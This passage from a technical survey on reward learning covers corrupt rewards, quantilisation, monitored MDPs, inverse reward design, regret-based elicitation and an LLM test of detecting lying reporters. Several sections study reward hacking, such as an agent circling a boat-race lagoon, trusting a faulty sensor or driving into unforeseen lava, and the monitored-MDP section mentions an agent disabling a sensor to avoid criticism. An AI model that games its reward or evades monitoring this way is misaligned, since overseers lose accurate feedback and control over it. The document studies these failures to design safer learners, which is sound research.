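1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

| Share of states that are corrupt | Best threshold δ | Average regret at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

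Under the same conditions, the reward maximiser and the cautious agent can both have an average regret close to 1. In the five rooms, the best threshold is 0.37, so the randomising agent picks from B, C, D and E. If A and E are corrupt, its true reward averages 0.5, and its regret is 0.5 instead of 0.8.

A random choice is safer than a fixed one only because the locations of corrupt states are related to the agent's preferences. Everitt and colleagues compare the method to shuffling a list before running Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on most lists and slow on a few. They speculate that a quantiliser in the boat race could choose among many winning strategies by giving up only about 20 per cent of the points. That would work only if there were far more ways to win than to circle in the lagoon.

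Other common kinds of randomness lack this protection. In the ten-button example, one button takes the robot to room 1 and nine take it to room 2. The observed and true rewards are both 0.9 in room 1, but in room 2 the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. An ε-greedy learner that makes a random choice 10 per cent of the time presses the first button in 1 per cent of steps, for an average true reward of 0.009. Softmax choice gives each action a probability that rises with its estimated value. Since the first button looks slightly worse than the others, the robot presses it at most one time in ten, for an average true reward of at most 0.09. A quantiliser chooses at random between the rooms rather than the buttons, so its average true reward is 0.45.

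In most tasks an agent can't collect reward by staying in one state, so it has to choose among policies. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies may not help, because a corrupt state with many routes in and out can supply the reward for nearly all of them. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states. Each state in a set of k states must contribute at least δ/k to its policy's average observed reward, and the agent chooses each policy with probability proportional to the size of its set. If the sets contain n states in total, regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/n).

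This guarantee is often weak. If a policy cycles through four states and two of them show a reward of 1, those two contribute a quarter each, so δ is at most 0.5. When the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding states, δ is close to zero. The procedure also requires the agent to evaluate every fixed policy, which is impractical.

Quantilisation lowers the agent's reward even when every reading is correct. If 4 per cent of states might be corrupt and true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent loses about 0.1 per step by not choosing the best state. The drawbacks are greater on hard tasks, where good plans are rare. An agent that needs a one-in-a-million plan has to draw from the top millionth, and a dangerous plan may then become a million times as likely as before. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limited optimisation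 of this kind will reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and not just the harmful part.

### Experiments in a grid world

Everitt and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, and the task never restarted. Each learner ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward, and its last row is for choosing with equal probability among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

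| Learner | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε-greedy with 10% random moves | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning, softmax | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice, calculated | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Ordinary Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92 and a true reward near zero. The quantilisers had similar observed rewards, and much higher true rewards than Q-learning when there were two or four goal tiles. Their results varied widely between runs because the agent settled on a single tile in each run.

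With one goal tile, however, the quantiliser with the theory's recommended threshold of 0.8 did little better than softmax. Its average corresponds to ending on the goal tile in roughly one run in 20. All three thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so they should select the same two tiles and lead to the goal in half the runs. The procedure as defined therefore does not explain the low scores. The regret bound of 0.36 does not apply here because it requires good states to be common, and most tiles are worth only 0.1.

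### Partial monitoring and paying to see the reward

Other models drop the assumption that the learner receives a reward at every step. The oldest is partial monitoring, a generalisation of the bandit in which the learner gets some feedback after each action, but not necessarily the reward. For example, a factory that ships a sealed item doesn't learn whether it was faulty, and opening the item to check would ruin it. The learner knows in advance what reward and feedback each combination of action and outcome produces. This knowledge links the feedback to the true reward, so the learner can work out which action is best even if the feedback never includes a reward.

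Games with two possible outcomes fall into four classes, according to whether the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. Researchers call these classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless, respectively. Ordinary bandit problems belong to the easy class. In a hopeless game, the learner cannot tell from the feedback which action is better.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied a problem in the hard class. The learner sees its reward only if it pays a query cost c, as when the reward is the result of an expensive medical test. It earns the reward either way. If Qₜ is 1 in rounds when it pays and 0 otherwise, its regret is

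E[ Σₜ (μ* − rₜ + c·Qₜ) ].

Telling apart two arms whose means differ by Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit each observation adds at most Δ to the regret, but here each adds at least c, however close the arms are. Failing to identify the better arm adds ΔT over T rounds. The two losses are of the same order when Δ is about T^(−1/3), which gives a regret of order T^(2/3). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

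The best strategy is to query in the early rounds and then stop for good, because a round without a query teaches the learner nothing and leaves fewer rounds in which to use new information. With arms of means 0.9 and 0.6, a query cost of 2 and 10,000 rounds, the learner might query 100 pulls of each arm. The query costs add up to 400, and pulling the worse arm loses another 30 in expected reward. The chance of then choosing the wrong arm is at most about 1.1 per cent, which adds no more than 33 to the expected loss and brings the total to at most about 463.

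Deciding when to stop querying is difficult without knowing the gap between the arms' mean rewards. One more observation rarely changes which arm looks best, so a learner that considers only the next query stops too early. The heuristic of Krueger and colleagues estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change which arm looks best, and queries only if their total cost is below a set multiple of the regret expected from committing now. In their experiments it never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across different query costs. In MDPs, the agent can also learn the transitions without querying and then skip queries about states it cannot avoid, such as the opening position in chess. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to planning in which the agent's beliefs form part of the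 state.

Each query is assumed to return an accurate sample of the reward for the current state and action. A query made in the shower would therefore return the sensor's false maximum, and the agent would still incur the query cost. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent whose description of the state leaves out nothing important could instead ask about past or hypothetical situations. That would make the feedback decoupled.

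### Monitored Markov decision processes

Paying a fee is a simple way for an agent to see its reward, but a household robot may instead have to wait until its owner comes home or move to a room with sensors. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) represents this with two linked processes, the environment and the monitor. Each has its own states, actions and rewards, and the monitor determines whether the agent sees the environment's reward or a blank. The paper calls what the agent sees the proxy reward, though it is an observed reward and not a function written to stand in for the true one. The agent aims to maximise the total of both processes' rewards, including those it does not see. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes an ordinary MDP as the special case in which the reward is always visible.

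The monitor changes what the agent sees, but not how good its behaviour is. If the robot spills water while its owner is out, it sees no negative reward, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not treat missing feedback as a sign that the owner doesn't mind, or conclude that disabling a sensor is a good way to avoid criticism. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a button turns monitoring on, and the agent loses some reward at every step while it is on. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and go straight to the goal, even though the agent never sees the reward it earns there.

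Parisi and colleagues allow the monitor to alter rewards, but the learning guarantees require a truthful monitor, which shows either the true reward or a blank. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that this requirement rules out pathological cases, such as a monitor that always shows 0. It also rules out the faulty sensor in the shower, which always shows 1.

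Even with a truthful monitor, some rewards may never be visible. Suppose going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore aim for the policy that would be best if every permanently hidden reward had its lowest possible value, which in this example means going up to the gold.

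An agent that assumes the worst too early will never look for rewards that are merely hard to see. Their algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In some it seeks out rewards it has not yet seen, and in the others it follows the best policy under the pessimistic assumption. The number of steps at which its policy is more than ε worse than the target is at most of order

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ),

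leaving out logarithms, where H is the longest episode and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of seeing a reward. If the monitor works only 5 per cent of the time, the bound is 20 times as large as if it always works. In tests on 48 small tasks, the algorithm beat the best earlier method on 43 and matched it on the other five. On a task with a 5 per cent monitor, knowing in advance how the monitor worked reduced the steps needed by 30 per cent.

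The agent can be pessimistic here because it can tell a blank from a number. In room E, it sees a 1 and has no sign that this reading is unreliable.

### Imperceptible rewards

Someone who donates to a malaria charity may never see the result, although an investigation could in principle find it. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) studies agents in this position, which do not perceive their reward but can estimate it with an experiment that may take time and spoil what they were doing.

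Some assumption about the reward is necessary. Suppose one state is worth 1 and another 0, and the agent has two actions but always makes the same observation. Either the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad one, or the reverse. The agent knows the reward function and can undo any mistake, but it can never discover which action is right.

In this example, the agent can also replace the hidden reward with its expected value, which is 1/2 at every step whatever the agent does. This leaves its expected total reward unchanged, but its regret measured in the substitute reward is zero. Measured in the hidden reward, it loses about 1/2 per step compared with an agent that knows which action is right.

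The two states in the example have different rewards, but nobody could observe any difference between them. Kosoy excludes such cases by requiring the reward to depend only on what the agent would observe if it took various actions from that point on. The reward must also vary continuously, and the reward of a random mixture of situations must be the average of their rewards. Under these conditions, there is always an experiment that is certain to end and whose result is an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began. For example, a robot may have to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball clearly but doesn't know which metal is heavier, and it can find out by experimenting with a ball.

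The learning algorithm alternates between acting and experimenting. It draws a hypothesis about the environment from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a random length of time, and then runs the experiment. For an environment with visible states and no traps, Kosoy proves that the average loss per step, compared with an agent that knows the environment, is at most of order

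∛[ (τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) ].

Here t is the longest expected duration of the experiment, τ measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run, and D₁ and D₂ measure the complexity of the set of possible reward functions. A discount factor γ corresponds to a horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Ignoring the logarithm, the total loss therefore grows as the horizon to the power 2/3, the same rate as for bandits with a query cost. The model also covers experiments in which the agent pays a fixed fee to see the reward immediately.

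The experiment is now the link to the true reward, and the designer has to supply one that is unbiased. If the robot's scales are wrong, it will reliably learn to sort the balls by the wrong weight.

### Giving a language model a verified record

In September 2026, Nik Khah used the two-button game to test whether language models can tell from one verified record if the reporter is lying. There were four situations: the payouts had swapped, the reporter had begun to lie, both had happened, or neither had. Each model answered for 64 versions of the game in four wordings.

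| Model | Called an honest reporter a liar, payouts unchanged | Called an honest reporter a liar, payouts swapped | Called a liar honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16% | 24% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 26% | 48% | 0.4% |

The models were much better at detecting a lying reporter than at recognising an honest one. Misreading the prompt explains only part of this difference. When the prompt stated the answer outright, all three models gave it at least 96 per cent of the time if the payouts had not changed. If the payouts had swapped, Qwen2.5-72B got 11 per cent of these prompts wrong and Llama 26 per cent, so their figures in that column are less reliable.

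Irrelevant details affected how the models judged honest reporters. Qwen2.5-72B was right 35 percentage points more often when the record concerned the fifth round than the sixth, though the payouts were the same. Llama's accuracy depended more on which letter stood for "honest". It also fell from 96 to 71 per cent when a prompt that already gave the answer included a record that agreed with the reporter. Telling the models that swaps were about as common as lies made almost no difference.

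All three models date from 2024, and the test did not allow them to write out their reasoning. Nik Khah notes that doing so might help them clear honest reporters, so the error rates may not apply to newer models that reason before answering.

Another question asked which of two new buttons was the winning one, given the same reporter's announcements. A model that has identified a liar should pick the button reported as losing. When they had correctly called the reporter a liar, the Qwen models did this only 12 to 20 per cent of the time, and Llama 37 to 44 per cent. They mostly chose the button the liar had recommended.

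## Inverse reward design and inference about the intended reward

An agent can misread the reward function a designer writes. Most algorithms treat that function as the definition of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating it as evidence about the goal, interpreted in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

In their example, Alice builds a robot that has to drive to a target over dirt and grass. Her proxy reward favours getting there quickly and staying off the grass. It leaves out lava because she never imagines that the robot will meet any. A robot that maximises the proxy may later drive into lava. A reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour in Alice's lava-free tests, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

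### The reward design problem and its inverse

A reward design problem has four parts:

- the true reward r*, which the designer knows only implicitly;
- a training environment M, which is an MDP without a reward function;
- a set of proxy rewards from which the designer can choose;
- a model of the agent, which gives the probability of each trajectory in M for each proxy.

The designer looks for the proxy that makes the agent earn the most true reward in M. This formulation comes from Singh and colleagues, who deliberately used rewards that differed from fitness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that the proxy differs from the true reward because designers make mistakes.

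In the inverse problem, the agent has to infer r*. It knows the other three parts, as well as the proxy that the designer chose and a space of possible true rewards.

To do this it needs a model of how designers choose. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps, grass cells and lava cells on a trajectory. Let f(v) be the average feature counts that the agent produces in M when it uses the weights v. If the true weights are w, the designer writes the proxy ŵ with probability

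P(ŵ | w, M) = exp(β w·f(ŵ)) / Z(w), with Z(w) = Σᵥ exp(β w·f(v)),

where the sum runs over all the proxies available. The exponent contains the true reward that the proxy earns in training, so better proxies are more likely. The number β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior,

P(w | ŵ, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·f(ŵ)) / Z(w).

Suppose the robot can reach the target in training by two routes. One takes six steps on dirt, and the other takes four steps, one of which crosses grass. Each step has a reward of −1. Alice can write one of two proxies, one leading to each route, and she writes the one that leads to the dirt route. The robot considers two equally likely hypotheses, that grass is harmless or that crossing it subtracts a further 5. The dirt route is worth −6 under both, so the numerator of the likelihood is the same. The grass route is worth −4 if grass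 is harmless and −9 if it is not. With β = 1, the probability that Alice writes the dirt-route proxy is 12 per cent under the first hypothesis and 95 per cent under the second. The posterior probability that grass is harmful is therefore 89 per cent. With β = 0.1 it is only 56 per cent.

All the evidence in this example comes from Z, which accounts for the proxies Alice could have written but didn't. No training route crosses lava, however, so its feature count is zero for every proxy, and its weight drops out of both the numerator and Z. If lava's weight is independent of the other terrains' weights under the prior, its posterior equals its prior.

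### Why Z is hard to compute

Z has only two terms when there are two proxies, but when the weights are real-valued it is an integral over infinitely many proxies. The robot has to solve a planning problem to evaluate the integrand for each proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations.

The first method draws a finite sample of proxies, plans with each of them and adds up the results. It worked better when the sum also included the candidate w.

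The second replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over trajectories:

Z(w) = ( ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ )^β,

where φ(ξ) is the feature counts of trajectory ξ. This turns the problem into a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment and then pretends that Alice demonstrated the result β times. The more it trusts her as a designer, the more demonstrations it pretends to have seen.

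### The lava example

Suppose the prior, and therefore the posterior, gives a lava cell a weight of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. In a new environment, the robot can go round some lava or take a shortcut across two lava cells, which saves four steps, each with a reward of −1. Compared with going round, the shortcut is worth −16, 4 or 24. The expected gain is 4, so a planner that maximises expected value takes the shortcut, while one that maximises the worst case goes round because the shortcut could be worth −16.

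The expected-value planner acts as if lava had its average weight, which here is 0, the same as in Alice's proxy, so the inference doesn't change its behaviour. It would go round the lava only if the average were below −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They draw a sample of weights from the posterior and look for the trajectory that does best under the least favourable weights in the sample.

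The choice made by worst-case planning depends on which option is assigned a value of zero, a problem that planning by expected value does not have. The calculation above assigns 0 to going round. If the shortcut is assigned 0 instead, going round is worth 16, −4 or −24, and the same planner takes the shortcut. A preliminary test compared three reference points: the starting state, the average feature counts from training, and a measure of the total reward an environment offers. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps.

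Taking the worst case separately at each step also helped, although this is more pessimistic because it lets the weights change along the way. It probably helped because the sample of weights was small, and a small sample is more likely to contain a bad value for each terrain than a single set of weights that is bad for every terrain at once.

A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this rule on a small grid where an expert's demonstration left the reward of one tile unknown. Under the average reward, crossing the tile had a value of 8.0 and going around it had a value of 5.2. When the planner subtracted two standard deviations from the reward, the value of crossing fell to 2.7 and the planner went around.

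### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they call Lavaland. Training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and there were four conditions:

1. **Side effects.** The robot has an indicator for each terrain, including lava, but meets no lava in training.
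2. **Reward hacking.** Two sensors report the terrain and always agree in training. In the tests, lava looks like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other.
3. **Raw observations.** The robot has no terrain indicators. Each cell produces 50 numbers whose distribution depends on the terrain, and the proxy is a linear fit to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target.
4. **Classifier features.** A classifier trained on the three familiar terrains labels each cell, and the proxy assigns a reward to each label.

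In the first two conditions, robots that used inverse reward design with worst-case planning reliably avoided the lava, unlike robots that treated the proxy as the true reward. The results with raw observations were similar, even though the robot was not told that lava existed. Lava produces unusual combinations of the 50 numbers, and many weights for those combinations fit the training behaviour equally well, including some that give lava a very low reward.

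Every method did worse with classifier features. The literal robot was more likely to find at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as the target. Inverse reward design was also harder, because the only information it had about the training terrain was the classifier's labels.

A robot that avoided everything unfamiliar would have scored perfectly on this measure, since the only new terrain was harmful. The experiments therefore do not measure how much reward a cautious robot gives up. In the lava example, a robot that goes round gives up 24 in reward if lava is in fact worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid unforeseen good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They expect the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer.

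They admit several other limits. The method solves planning problems during inference, which is slow in complex environments. It needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, for instance, probably no weighted sum of them would express what Alice wants. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are independent, but real designers may make the same mistake systematically.

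The method also assumes that the proxy works well in the training environment, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* lists this among the assumptions it avoids. The assumption matters in the boat race because the designers chose the points for a game that included the lagoon. If the agent's model of training includes the lagoon, the proxy leads to circling there, and the inference counts the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

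### Asking the designer for more

Even a proxy reward that works perfectly in training reveals little more than which behaviour is best there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the right flight in training, a non-stop one for $7, and doesn't notice that she has left out overnight flights. Inverse reward design would correctly leave the program uncertain about her view of overnight flights, but it would still have to choose which flight to buy.

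The program asks Alice to choose between a few reward functions. In one example, the first leads to a $6 overnight flight and the second to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but her choice of the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. The program picks the question expected to be most informative about the true reward, and updates its posterior after each answer. It can also fix most of the weights and ask Alice to set one or two.

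Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flight choice and on a grid with hot and cold objects, measuring regret in 100 new environments. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to lower regret than ordinary inverse reward design, and well-chosen questions reduced it further. The method also worked when the true reward included interactions between features that the questions did not mention. When the program's model wrongly left out interactions, its uncertainty became low but its regret was high.

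The simulated designers followed the formula for P(ŵ | w, M) exactly, with the same β that the program used, so the tests don't show how well real people would answer. The questions also can't provide any information about lava, because they concern behaviour in a training environment that has none.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested a different variant with real users. The designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment instead of adjusting one reward until it works in all of them. The method assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's choice for one environment does not depend on the others, so the posterior is the prior multiplied by one likelihood for each environment. The proxies don't have to agree, because only the behaviour that each produces in its own environment matters. For example,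 one may give breaking a vase a weight of −1 and another −50.

Thirty people designed rewards for a grid world, and 60 people designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a table and a vase. On average, writing separate proxies took 51.4 per cent less time than writing a joint proxy and led to 69.8 per cent less regret in new environments. Separate proxies still led to less regret when Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the joint proxy.

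Further studies varied the difficulty of the problem. The separate method did best when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. It had no clear advantage when they contained only two, which makes both methods easy, or all five, which makes each separate problem as complicated as the joint one. The time saved was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine. Participants saw the trajectory they were meant to produce, so they did not have to decide what they wanted.

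### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

All these methods rely on a model of how people's choices follow from what they want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how a slightly wrong model affects the reward inferred from someone's behaviour. They measure errors as distances between rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 0.5 is already very large.

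They prove that no continuous model of behaviour guarantees an error below 1 in the inferred reward if the observed policy can differ even slightly from the one the model predicts. Suppose someone chooses tea or coffee with probability proportional to exp(reward). They choose tea 50.025 per cent of the time if tea is worth 0.001 more, and 49.975 per cent of the time if coffee is worth 0.001 more. An error of 0.05 percentage points in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The distance measure ignores the scale of rewards, so this reversal has the largest possible error, 1, even though someone who is nearly indifferent loses little from it.

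A second result is that if the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's real one, the standard models cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. This is because some changes to a reward have no effect on behaviour. For any function Φ, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the ranking of policies under the discount factor γ unchanged, because the added terms cancel between successive steps.

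Suppose the algorithm assumes γ = 0.99, but the person's discount factor is 0.98. The algorithm cannot determine from behaviour whether the reward includes a term 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Under a factor of 0.98, all of this term cancels except 0.01Φ(s′). If Φ is 1,000 in one room and 0 elsewhere, the inferred reward can contain a spurious bonus of 10 for entering that room.

The same happens if the algorithm is slightly wrong about the transition probabilities. But an error in the parameter for how consistently a person picks the better option only rescales the reward, so it doesn't change the inferred ranking.

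These are worst-case results over a very large class of rewards. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the class could rule out the harmful cases, as long as the restricted class still contains the true reward. Alice's robot considers only weighted sums of a few terrain features, which excludes most functions Φ. The theorems also concern observed behaviour, not written rewards. But the second approximation for Z treats the proxy as a set of demonstrations, so a robot that is wrong about how Alice's training environment worked could run into the same problem.

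### Minimising regret over a set of possible rewards

Inverse reward design comes with no regret bound. The oldest way to get one drops the probabilities and keeps only a set of rewards that could be true. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call the observability of reward "a convenient fiction" and start from such a set, ℛ. The maximum regret of a policy π is

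max over r in ℛ of [ J(best policy for r, r) − J(π, r) ],

where J(π, r) is the expected total of reward r under π. The minimax-regret policy makes this as small as possible. If its maximum regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward in ℛ is the true one.

This differs from maximising the worst-case value, as the lava example shows. The last column is for a robot that takes the shortcut with probability 0.6.

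| Weight of a lava cell | Regret of the shortcut | Regret of going round | Regret of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 16 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| +10 | 0 | 24 | 9.6 |
| Maximum | 16 | 24 | 9.6 |

The worst-case planner goes around the lava. This option has the highest maximum regret because regret includes the gain missed if lava turns out to be good. The minimax-regret policy is the mixture, which enters the lava more often than not, so a designer who thinks lava could be catastrophic may still prefer the worst-case planner. Unlike that planner's choice, the minimax-regret policy does not depend on which option is assigned zero reward.

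Regan and Boutilier compute the policy by alternating two steps. The first finds the best policy against a short list of rewards, and the second finds the reward in ℛ under which this policy has the most regret and adds it to the list. The second step is slow in large problems, but a faster approximation changed the minimax regret by well under 10 per cent on average.

The program can also use this calculation to choose its questions, which have the form "is r(s, a) at least b?". It asks about states and actions that matter to its current policy or to the policy that would beat it. Suppose lava's weight lies between −10 and 10. If Alice says that it is below 0, the best mixture has a maximum regret of 3.2. If she then says that it is below −5, going round is certainly right and the regret is zero, although the weight could still be anything from −10 to −5.

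In tests on 20 random MDPs with 50 unknown rewards each, the method reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, when the total width of the intervals in which the rewards might lie was still 67.8 per cent of its original value. On a problem of sharing computing resources between servers, with 900 state-action pairs, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the pairs.

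The guarantee requires that ℛ contains the true reward, that the program knows the transition probabilities and that all the answers are correct. The feedback is decoupled because the agent doesn't have to be in a state for a question about it to be answered. The bound applies to a single use of the policy, so over T uses it allows a total loss of δT, which grows linearly with T unless questions reduce δ to zero.

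Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise the idea to other kinds of feedback. A demonstration or a comparison between trajectories rules out some rewards, and the learner minimises its largest possible loss over the rest. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback and plan as if it were true. The lowest value the learner can achieve for its largest possible loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for a given purpose. Alice's proxy doesn't restrict lava's weight, so if that weight lies between −10 and 10, her training has an uninformativeness of 9.6 for choosing between the two routes.

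### Repairing a proxy with preferences

A learner that keeps getting feedback after deployment can aim for a bound on its regret over time. *Repairing Reward Functions* describes a method that writes the true reward as the proxy plus a correction,

r*(s, a, s′) = r̂(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

and learns g by asking people which of two trajectories they prefer. One trajectory usually comes from a policy trained on the current corrected reward, and the other from a reference policy, such as an earlier controller. If the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, the method tries to leave it alone. If not, it prefers to lower the reward of the worse trajectory, since most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high.

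For one version of the method, total regret over T rounds is at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- the total true reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features;
- a person prefers the first trajectory with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is its true total minus that of the second;
- the weights and features stay within known limits;
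- when the two usual policies would not be informative enough, the learner instead compares the two policies about which it is most uncertain.

The bound matches, up to constants, an earlier bound for learning the whole reward from preferences, so the theorem does not show that starting from a proxy helps. The constants can also be large. One of them, κ, grows as preferences become more predictable, because a comparison with an obvious answer carries little information. κ is about 22,000 when the product of the limits on weights and features is 10.

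The version used in the experiments leaves out the extra comparisons because finding the most uncertain policies is impractical in large problems, so the √T bound does not apply to it. A weaker theorem shows that once its policy stops changing, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy, provided that preferences are free of noise and depend on regret. The experiments involved traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a grid where tomatoes appear watered whenever the agent stands at a sprinkler, and a program generated the preferences from the true reward. The method matched or beat every alternative within the limits set on the number of preferences. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer eventually made performance worse.

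### Learning from an expert's choices

The strongest regret bounds come from a setting where the learner never observes a reward at all. In online inverse linear optimisation, an expert has fixed weights w* that the learner cannot see. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, give the example of a junior doctor learning from a senior one. For each patient t there is a set of treatments, each described by d attributes such as effectiveness and side effects. The junior doctor recommends a treatment x̂ₜ and then sees the senior doctor's choice, xₜ. Regret is

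Σₜ w*·(xₜ − x̂ₜ),

the total shortfall according to the senior doctor's own criterion.

With the weights and attributes scaled to length at most 1, the algorithm's total regret is at most 22d, where d is the number of attributes, regardless of the number of patients, T. For ten attributes, the bound is 220. Earlier efficient methods had bounds that grew with log T. Google's AI system Cogentic found the main proof with no human input after the first prompt.

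The learner keeps an estimate of w*. When the expert's choice differs from its own, the learner moves the estimate towards the attributes on which the expert's choice is higher, taking smaller steps in directions where it has already made many corrections. With a single attribute, the squared step sizes shrink roughly as 1/t², so their sum stays finite, whereas in the usual update they shrink as 1/t and their sum grows as log T.

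The learner may never identify w*, because different weights can lead to the same choices. Skalse and Abate's results therefore do not rule out a bound like this one, which counts only mistakes in choices that arise. The expert is also present in every new situation. A robot that met lava in this setting might make a mistake the first time, but it would then see what Alice would have done. In inverse reward design, Alice is no longer there to show it. The bound also limits the loss from a single mistake to 2, so it does not cover a first mistake that destroys the robot.

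The expert does not have to be perfect, as long as each choice is at least as good as the learner's recommendation by the expert's own criterion. If some choices fall short by a total of C, regret is of order d + C. But if the expert's criterion is wrong, as when the senior doctor cares too much about cost, the learner acquires the same fault even though its regret stays small.

The algorithm must know an upper limit on C beforehand. Its steps shrink so fast that the estimate can move only a limited total distance. Corrupted choices could push the estimate too far away for it to recover, and the learner would then lose a fixed amount per round even if every later choice were uncorrupted. Arm elimination fails for a similar reason when it permanently drops the best arm. Cai and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve order d + C without knowing a limit on C.

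Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, need no such limit, but only for sets of options with a structure called M-convexity. An example is choosing a fixed number of items from a list, where a choice is optimal exactly when no single swap would improve it. If the expert takes apples and pears but leaves plums, both must be worth more than plums. The learner draws an arrow for each such comparison and recommends according to any ranking that agrees with the arrows. Every wrong recommendation adds at least one arrow. Ten items form 45 pairs, so with an honest expert the learner draws at most 45 arrows and makes at most 45 mistakes.

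If the arrows form a loop, with apples above plums and plums above apples, at least one of the choices was corrupted. The learner then erases all the arrows and starts again. Each restart erases at least one corrupted choice, so C corrupted rounds cause at most C restarts. With a more refined way of choosing the ranking, regret is of order (C + 1)·d log d. The proof requires that no two items have the same weight. For ten items and 100 corrupted rounds, the bound is about 2,300, ignoring constants, compared with 110 for the method of Cai and colleagues, which must be given an upper limit on the corruption.

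## Why regret analysis rarely asked whether the reward was right

Statisticians have studied the bandit problem since 1933, but the corrupt reward MDP and inverse reward design date from 2017, and the corruption level C from 2018. This delay has at least six possible explanations. Only one comes from researchers themselves, who say they assume a known reward in MDPs because the transitions are harder to learn. The other five are inferences from the problems researchers chose and the results they could prove.

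### Payoffs that seemed easy to measure

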